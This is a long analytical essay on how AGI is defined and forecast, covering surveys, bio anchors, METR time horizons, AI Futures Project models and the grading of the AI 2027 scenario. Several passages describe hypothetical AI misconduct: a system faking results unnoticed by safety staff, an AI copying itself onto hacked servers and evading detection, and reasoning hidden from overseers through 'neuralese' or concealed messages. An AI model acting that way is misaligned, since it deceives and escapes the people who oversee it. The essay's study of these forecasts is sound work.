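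OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition describes a capability, but which work counts as economically valuable depends partly on the market. If AI makes translation nearly free, people may spend less on it, and translation would then make up a smaller share of economically valuable work. The charter also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses a similar definition but emphasizes measurable performance instead of autonomy.

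Surveys more often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, defines it as AI that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used the same name for AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The dates from the two surveys therefore refer to different milestones. The AI Impacts milestone is much more demanding, because a single task that AI can't yet do can delay it.

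In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this using a list of abilities that psychologists derived from people's test results. Ten abilities, including mathematics, reading and writing, working memory, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories, each count for 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories.

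A definition that lists faculties is closer to mechanism than the other definitions. Someone who wants an assistant to remember last month's project may not care whether it has learned anything or just looks up its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. They have a point if the notes stop working on longer projects, but a test with a long project would also reveal that problem. Weighting the faculties equally is also hard to justify, since a system with no long-term memory could still score up to 90 percent, or 80 percent if it also had nothing to retrieve.

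### Judging capabilities and not processes

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, argues for defining AGI by what a system can do, whatever its mechanism. Under this definition, a system doesn't have to think like a person, understand or be conscious. Scientists have no agreed way to measure consciousness, and a system might do the work without it. The paper also argues for judging a system by what it could do if people used it, because law and public opinion can delay deployment.

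"Levels of AGI" proposed separate scales for generality and performance. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. Forecasters can therefore give a date for each level instead of arguing about which one counts as AGI. But the paper did not supply a set of tasks, so two forecasters could both predict competent AGI by 2028 and disagree afterwards about whether it had arrived.

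François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had already given a reason to care about process in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone shows little about intelligence, because a developer can achieve it at almost any fixed task with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. *Levels of AGI* partly meets this objection by counting the ability to learn new tasks as something a general system must have. A forecaster can also partly meet it by specifying unfamiliar tasks and limiting practice, without specifying the system's design.

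How a system works also matters for predicting what it will do outside the test, as the chess programs showed. This may be the main question for safety, since two systems with equal scores could behave very differently when nobody is checking. These are good reasons to study how a system works, but they seldom justify writing a particular design into the milestone.

### How wording moves the dates

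The Forecasting Research Institute started a series of expert surveys in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and the institute at first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance.

The survey asked experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and that everyone would recognise it, should answer 23 percent. So should an expert who is sure progress will be moderate but expects 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised how the result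 was presented, and a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute then changed its report to match the question. The number is still useful for comparing later waves of the panel, but readers can't treat it as the probability of rapid progress.

The format of the answer can matter even more. The same critique describes a 2023 survey on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, their median was 5 percent. When they had to answer "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Extinction is an extreme case because most people have never thought about its probability, but few people have a settled probability for AGI either.

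AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked some researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and others when "full automation of labor" would, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Milestone | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 50 percent date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
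| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the difference to deployment, because full automation requires machines to be in use. But the survey's definition refers to machines that "could be built", so both milestones are capabilities. If a machine can do every task better and more cheaply, it's hard to think of an occupation it couldn't do. The 69-year gap therefore probably comes from what people picture when they read "task" and "occupation". It is about five times the change in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT had just made many researchers reconsider.

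AI Impacts also asked some respondents for the year by which a milestone would reach a certain probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a certain year. In its 2016 survey, the second group's answers consistently implied later dates. These results suggest that a median of 2047 is too uncertain to support a decision that would change if the figure were 2060, though they don't show which answer is right. The figure is also old, since the researchers answered before almost all of AI's recent progress in mathematics and software.

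### A question with tests attached

The forecasting site Metaculus tried to avoid these problems by defining "weakly general AI" through four tests. A single system must:

- pass a text-based Turing test (convincing judges that it is human) of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90 percent on a hard set of questions about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
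- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms of its first level after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified". It should, for example, be able to explain its answer to an exam problem or describe what it sees while it plays, so that nobody can pass by combining four specialised programs. This requirement rules out the narrow success that made chess misleading, but it is harder to judge than a score. For instance, it is unclear whether a language model that calls a separate game-playing program would count.

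Some of the tests have held up better than others. GPT-4 reached the required level in SAT mathematics in 2023, but a model that has learned from much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than the limit of ten SAT exams. That limit was meant to ensure that the system could reason, but now it mostly rules out the usual way of training. The last Loebner contest took place in 2019, so someone has to decide what counts as an equivalent test. A program called Go-Explore mastered *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018, but with far more than 100 hours of play, and few companies have a reason to train a general model on an old game within that limit. As with the 2016 survey's Go milestone, the date when a system passes this test may depend mostly on whether anyone tries.

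### From computation to a date

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the most influential attempt to reason from a mechanism to a timeline. Its target was transformative AI, and it assumed that developers would get there by training larger neural networks. The calculation had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10^15 operations per second.
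2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. One anchor was everything a brain computes from birth to adulthood, or 10^15 operations for about 10^9 seconds, which makes 10^24. Others assumed a network about as powerful as a brain and varied how far ahead it must learn to plan. The largest was all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted these into one probability distribution.
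3. Forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement, and how quickly spending and cheaper chips would increase the computation available.
4. For each year, find the probability that the available computation exceeds the requirement.

Cotra's median was in the early 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with being right that larger training runs would drive progress, but thinks the date is about twenty years too late. He draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the models' inputs with what had happened. It covered Cotra's model and a 2023 version by Tom Davidson, who added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The first row under "Expected" below is calculated from the other two.

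| Yearly growth | Expected | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for the largest training run | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Alexander describes AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude away. Growth of 3.6 times a year would cover that distance in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would cover it in about 12 years. Counting from 2020, those rates give 2042 and 2032, close to the 2043 that Davidson's model originally produced and the 2030 that Crox got from it with the corrected inputs.

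The largest error was in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She then lowered the rate, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal. The unadjusted rate would have cut the 22 years to about 18. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 network had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main one.

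*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this is too generous to the method. On this view, the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and Cotra had no sound basis for her estimate. The evolution anchor is the clearest example, since most of its total comes from nematode worms, whose nervous systems have little to do with how humans became intelligent. Alexander replies in effect that the odd anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. But if two bad estimates cancel out, they do so by luck, which is no reason to trust the estimate between them.

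*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* and Alexander also disagree about Yudkowsky's objection that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. The paper cites test-time compute, which lets a model think for longer about each question, as such a change. Alexander considers it too small to count. Yudkowsky did not say in advance how large a change would have to be, so neither can show that the other is wrong. Anyone can check the growth rates now, but the compute requirement will remain uncertain until somebody builds a transformative system, and perhaps afterwards.

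### From a trend to a date

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure that does not depend on an estimate of what intelligence requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time humans took. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

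The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can do every two-hour task half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, and an employee who knows the code would often be quicker.

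The horizon has grown fast. In January 2026, when the best measured model managed about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the best models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

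*METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports an earlier expectation that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow faster than the rest. This argument from mechanism was sensible, but the slowdown hasn't happened yet.

A trend gives a date only after someone chooses an endpoint. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in mid-2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in mid-2028. METR's data can't show whether either horizon would be enough to automate a job.

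Measurement at the top of the range is also poor. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR marked everything above 16 hours as unreliable because too few tasks were hard enough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of growth, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. So the speed of the trend seems much better established than its current level.

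Time horizons also have uneven units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem, since none has units of constant size as a thermometer does. A straight line on the graph can still predict future time horizons well, but it is weak evidence that AI's underlying capability is improving at a steady rate.

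The most important doubt is about what the tasks represent. METR could originally use only tasks with clear, automatic scoring, which are also the easiest to train on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

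In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon implied by METR's trend was 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR horizons from another index, so the ratios are rough. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, any milestone would arrive about five doublings, or a year and a half, later than the trend implies. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that progress on real work is slower than METR's trend suggests and that the delay would keep growing.

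### Mixing trends with a causal model

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, once called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". It now uses the measure as one of three inputs. Its model forecasts the date of the "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition doesn't specify how AI would reach that point, and it avoids arguments about which tasks matter. But it is hard to check whether the point has been reached, because no company is likely to face that choice and outsiders would have to guess which option it would prefer.

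In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described three ways to estimate when this will happen. One extrapolates the time horizon, another the revenue of the leading AI company, and the third the speed-up that AI gives programmers. Each forecaster combines the three, giving the most weight to the speed-up. A causal model then simulates how computing power, human labour and AI's own contribution to research change the pace.

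A simplified version of the speed-up method shows which inputs the answer depends on. It assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up for an automated coder at 20. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table varies only the current speed-up, using two other figures that Kokotajlo considered.

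| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (low end of a METR study) | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic employees' own estimate) | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

People who disagree widely about today's speed-up therefore get dates within about three years of one another. Dates from the time-horizon method can vary much more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures model, which sets whether each doubling comes faster than the last, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's own model has eight parameters, does not use time horizons, and assumes that AI never fully automates research. Its median date for automating 99 percent of AI research is late 2032.

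Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates in August. But the same people had chosen the parameters for all three, and the methods share assumptions about computing power, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that below 4 percent.

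| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first two rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestone in the last row is harder, since it requires AI that a company would prefer to all its human researchers, so the forecasts moved by even more than the difference between the dates. The forecasts are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Quoting "2027" without that condition presents a forecast of what is technically feasible as a forecast of what will happen.

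The November change relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company. METR thought any value from 1.3 to 3 was reasonable, and the published evidence for the estimate is heavily redacted. Simple extrapolations of other measures gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the new forecast doesn't depend on the causal model alone. But several of those measures also come from Anthropic or from employees' reports of their own productivity.

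### One question, worded three ways

"When will AI automate AI research?" could mean any of the things discussed above. The table turns it into three forecasts, with example thresholds.

| Kind | Forecast | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By the end of 2028, an AI system working without human help will match or beat expert teams on at least 15 of 30 new AI research projects, with the same computing budget. Judges will not know who did the work. | The best available systems take the test at the end of 2028, and none reaches 15. |
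| Impact | During 2028, AI will make progress at some leading AI company at least five times as fast as it would be without AI, according to METR. | METR assesses all the leading companies and finds a factor below five at each. |
| Mechanism | The first system to pass the capability test will be a language model whose network stays fixed while it works, so that it remembers earlier projects only through written notes. | The first system to pass changes its own network as it learns from each project. |

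One of the three forecasts can be true when another is false. If a system passes the test in June 2028 but the company has too few chips to run many copies, the first forecast is true and the second may be false. If no system passes, the capability forecast is false and the mechanism forecast is untested. The impact forecast could still come true, because people working with AI might reach a factor of five before AI could do the projects alone.

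Evidence that arrives before 2028 would also affect the capability, impact and mechanism forecasts differently. If METR's staff spend another year rejecting every evaluation that a model designs, the capability forecast should become less likely. A chip shortage would mainly make the impact less likely. If a company succeeds with networks that keep learning after training, that would count against the mechanism forecast but make the capability more likely.

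The capability forecast is the most expensive to settle because somebody has to think up thirty new projects, keep them secret, and pay expert teams to do them. If nobody does, the forecast should be void. The forecaster should name a cheaper substitute in advance, such as ten projects or a comparison with finished but unpublished research.

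## How much mechanism should an AI scenario contain?

A timeline forecast can leave open how AI will reach a milestone, but a scenario usually can't. Each event in a scenario has to bring about the next, so the author must describe causes, many of which are mechanisms. Every added detail makes the whole scenario less probable but can also make it more convincing, which is a problem for anyone who uses scenarios to judge what will happen.

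### Why naming a cause makes an event seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. An outcome alone must be at least as probable as the same outcome with a named cause, but the forecasters who saw the combination gave it more than three times the probability that the others gave the suspension alone. Two similar questions, one of them for Canadian students, had smaller effects in the same direction.

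| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

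Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought it arises because people find it natural to ask how likely the effect is if the cause occurs. That probability is often high, and it raises their estimate of the chance that both occur.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a man convicted of smuggling. Twenty-three percent thought it more likely that he had killed one of his employees than that he was a drug addict. That rose to 50 percent when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. An added cause tended to have this effect when it explained the event well, seemed fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have come to mind unprompted. A clever technical mechanism in an AI story probably meets all three conditions for most readers.

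None of the forecasters in Istanbul saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Someone who had not thought of an invasion of Poland might even have learned something from reading about it. But people also make the mistake when they see both statements. Of 115 students, 58 percent said that a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29 percent when the statement about age referred to a different man, which removed the causal link.

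*Burdensome Details*, an essay on the Istanbul experiment, advises forecasters to treat the word "and" as a warning and to cut the probability by at least a factor of four when they see it. It also suggests thinking of other reasons the two countries might suspend relations. The second suggestion is better, because the right reduction depends on how likely the added event is given the rest of the story.

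### Multiplying out a story

Here is a five-step AI story with invented probabilities. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

1. By the end of 2028, an AI company has a system that can do all the coding its best engineers can do (0.6).
2. The system reasons in a form that people can't read (0.5).
3. The company's safety staff fail to notice that the system is faking some results (0.6).
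4. A foreign government steals the system (0.4).
5. The US government responds by taking over the company (0.3).

The probability of the whole story is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.02. The average step has a probability of nearly 0.5, so a reader who accepts each one may greatly overestimate the probability of the whole story.

Step 2 is the mechanism, and deleting it makes the story only somewhat more likely. Suppose the staff would miss the faking only 20 percent of the time if they could read the system's reasoning. If the story doesn't specify whether they can, the chance that they miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4. The whole story then has a probability of about 0.029, a third higher than with step 2 included. Including step 2 lowers the story's probability by only a quarter because it makes step 3 more likely, whereas an unrelated detail with the same probability of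 0.5, such as the thieves' nationality, would halve it.

Multiplying the probabilities can also make a story look too improbable if the forecaster forgets that each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Fast progress that produces the coding system would also make several later events more likely. A story can also be useful without coming true in full. A company's safety staff might care only about the first three steps, which together have a probability of 0.18.

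Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason is that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. A careful plan can fail in dozens of ways, each too unlikely to be worth writing a scenario about, but their combined probability may be higher than the chance of success.

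### The case for writing it all down

When Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he knew that a detailed story would be wrong in many places. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He pointed out that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author already has in mind. Writing forwards forced him to keep asking what would really happen next, which "made it painfully obvious how little I know about the future".

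He expected the world to diverge quickly from the story, but he asked anyone who later held this against him to produce a story of their own, written in 2021, that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a fair demand of a critic who claims to be a better forecaster. It doesn't help readers decide how much to rely on the story, because the best of several detailed stories can still be mostly wrong.

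In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo what a story offers that ordinary forecasting questions don't. He said that writing one can reveal that a possibility has plot holes nobody can fix, or that each step of a possibility he had dismissed makes sense. He also said that people who argue about a "fast takeoff" may mean different things by it, and can find out by exchanging stories. He considers scenarios a complement to ordinary forecasts and agrees that each layer of speculation makes a scenario less probable. One section of his 2021 story, about how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings, answered a question he thought of only when he reached that point in the writing.

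Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues used much the same method for *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. They drafted it period by period, threw the draft away and did it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story, which has two endings, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems speed up its research until they surpass humans at everything. They wrote that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

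Detail also makes a forecast hard to revise. Kokotajlo's median date for the explosion in AI capabilities moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still working on the scenario. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, they left the story in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely year and changing the story would have been annoying. Many readers understandably took 2027 for the team's central estimate, and in November 2025 the team added a note that their medians had been somewhat later.

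*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, recommends that governments delay superintelligence by ten years. A low probability doesn't count against a plan the way it does against a prediction. The detail is still useful, because working through a plan step by step can show where it would fail.

### How the 2021 story turned out

Kokotajlo and Collier went through the story together. The labels in the second column are an interpretation.

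| Prediction | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Useful AI agents that browse the internet and run for long periods, around 2025 | Capability | Right |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts, 2025 | Capability | Happened in 2022, against people who didn't know they were playing an AI |
| Developers focus on making models run longer before they answer, 2025 | Mechanism | Right |
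| Agents come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy | Mechanism | Wrong |
| The US and China fight over chips with export controls, 2024 | Impact | Right, but about two years earlier |
| New factories ease the chip shortage, 2024 | Impact | Wrong |
| AI propaganda helps split the internet into ideological territories, by 2026 | Impact | Mostly wrong |

The two predictions about agents show how a capability forecast can be right even when its mechanism is wrong. Kokotajlo expected developers to merge language models with the game-playing programs of the 2010s. Developers did combine language models with those programs' training methods, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead of games. He called his version "totally wrong". He had also expected assistants to play video games with their users, and had not worked out how much it would cost to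 process the images with a model.

But he was right about a mechanism four years ahead when he predicted that models would run longer before answering. He says he looked at the models of 2021 and asked what the obvious next step would be. The same kind of reasoning produced the game-playing mistake, so it isn't reliable, though it seems to work better for predicting a general direction ("let it think for longer") than a specific recipe.

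The propaganda prediction is hard to score. Kokotajlo says he basically missed, but also that the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone realising, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

### What AI 2027 predicts

*AI 2027* mixes claims about capabilities with claims about mechanisms, so a scorer who wants to compare the two has to separate them first. The table sorts some of the more important claims, and the labels are again an interpretation.

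| Kind | Claim | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | Mid-2025 |
| Capability | An AI could hack into servers, copy itself there and evade detection | January 2027 |
| Capability | An AI can do any coding task the best engineer can, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
| Mechanism | OpenBrain builds data centres that can train a model with a thousand times GPT-4's computation | Late 2025 |
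| Mechanism | The leading model never stops training, and changes every day | January 2027 |
| Mechanism | Models reason and remember in a form people can't read | March 2027 |
| Impact | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster | Early 2026 |
| Impact | China nationalises AI research, then steals OpenBrain's model | Mid-2026 and February 2027 |
| Impact | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 |

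The most important mechanism *AI 2027* predicts is reasoning that people can't read. Today's language models do long calculations by writing notes to themselves, called a chain of thought. They write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. Inside the model, information travels as vectors, which are lists of several thousand numbers. A model that fed such a vector back into itself, instead of a token, could pass on more than 1,000 times as much information at each step. *AI 2027* calls this "neuralese", because people couldn't read the vectors as they read English.

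The team also explained why companies were not already using neuralese. When a model trains on an existing sentence, it can practise predicting every word at once, since all the earlier words are known. With neuralese, each step needs a vector from the step before, so the model has to go through the sentence in order, which leaves expensive chips idle. The team expected neuralese to become worthwhile by April 2027 because techniques would improve and a larger share of training would happen after this first stage.

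So far this is a good mechanism forecast, because it gives a date and a reason, and it could be proved wrong. The team then added that if it fails, something "functionally similar" may happen. Models might think in efficient artificial languages, or companies might train the English reasoning to look nice, so that AIs learn to pass hidden messages in it. The plot depends only on the broader claim that overseers can't tell what the AI is thinking, which could come true in several ways. The broader claim is more probable but harder to refute, because somebody has to decide how misleading the English must be before it counts. The team also acknowledged that models might still reason in mostly faithful English when they automate AI research, in which case the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

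Other people have turned the narrow version into scorable forecasts. In Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025), the median answer was June 2027, and the middle half of the probability ran from mid-September 2026 to mid-September 2028. Only 13 people had answered, and the question concerns public release, whereas OpenBrain keeps its model private. A critic's rival list, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, predicts that language models will still reason in text at the end of 2027 and that people will broadly agree that the models have reached a plateau. The second prediction looks unlikely now, so the critic could easily be right about the mechanism and wrong about the capability.

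### Grading the story so far

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 meant that events were on schedule and 0.5 that they were moving half as fast as predicted. The combined pace was about 0.65, but the individual measures varied widely.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | From 72% to 85% | 74.5% |
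| Length of coding tasks AI can do with 80% reliability | A curve from the team's model | 1.04 times the predicted pace, or 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published, which contained an error |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Well behind |
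| Computing power | Several measures | Mostly on schedule, except perhaps the largest training run |

The 0.65 figure is an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 0.75, mainly because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure because they are most unsure how capable a given amount of computing power will make a model. That is reasonable, but the headline number therefore depends partly on a judgement about which predictions matter.

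They used the pace to shift the story's dates. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace, 0.65, gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Lifland and Kokotajlo treated the qualitative predictions more loosely. They commented on each passage without scoring it and concluded that most were on pace. Some of the successes were easy. For example, they acknowledge that companies were already training models to follow a written specification when AI 2027 came out. They also gave themselves credit for the "spirit" of a prediction that people would send coding agents instructions through Slack or Teams, though few people seem to have done so. They marked the scenario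 down for giving OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, when the real gap between the top American companies was about two months at most.

By August, the same team estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that real events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the story's speed. The estimate may have risen partly because they removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the big miss on SWE-bench. They thought the story's early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate because China had apparently not merged its AI projects, but the story's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind still looked roughly right.

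Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they chose. They suspected that the survey was a poor measure. A reader replied that their own impression came from talking to people who care about AI. Another objection was that public attention shouldn't count towards the pace at all, because AI doesn't improve faster when people notice it. One of the team agreed that perhaps they should have left it out, which would have made their forecast dates earlier. Mixing impacts with capabilities in one score can therefore move a timeline for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities.

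In February, the story's prediction about the speed-up of AI research looked like its worst, but it now looks fairly good. The story implied a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and a rough estimate from November put the factor at 1.7 for Anthropic, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) is an independent grading of 53 of the story's predictions by one person, who used AI agents to gather evidence. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51 percent of the total, or 87 percent excluding the predictions that were emerging or not yet testable.

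The compiler thinks most capability predictions are running late while those about safety, security and governance are arriving early. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which lists only four predictions as behind. The main example of an early risk is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by itself, about a year before an AI does this in the story. But if finding security flaws counts as a capability, the gap between capabilities and risks shrinks, and it is more accurate to say that AI improved faster at hacking than at the benchmark the team had picked.

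Assessments of the dates have changed from month to month. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline behind the story, had been the most cautious contributor. Its one-year retrospective noted that by January 2026 the other forecasters had moved much closer to its date of 2032. By November, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved back to 2027.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (2024) is a useful comparison because it argues for a few large claims instead of telling a story. A scorecard two years later rated eight of them. Three were on track: that models would overtake college graduates at knowledge work, that effective computing power would grow about tenfold a year, and that investment would soar. Four were still open or too early to judge. The one clear failure was the prediction that open-source AI would fade, since openly available models were only months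 behind the best. Even that failure is debatable, because the very best models are still proprietary.

### Did the capability claims do better?

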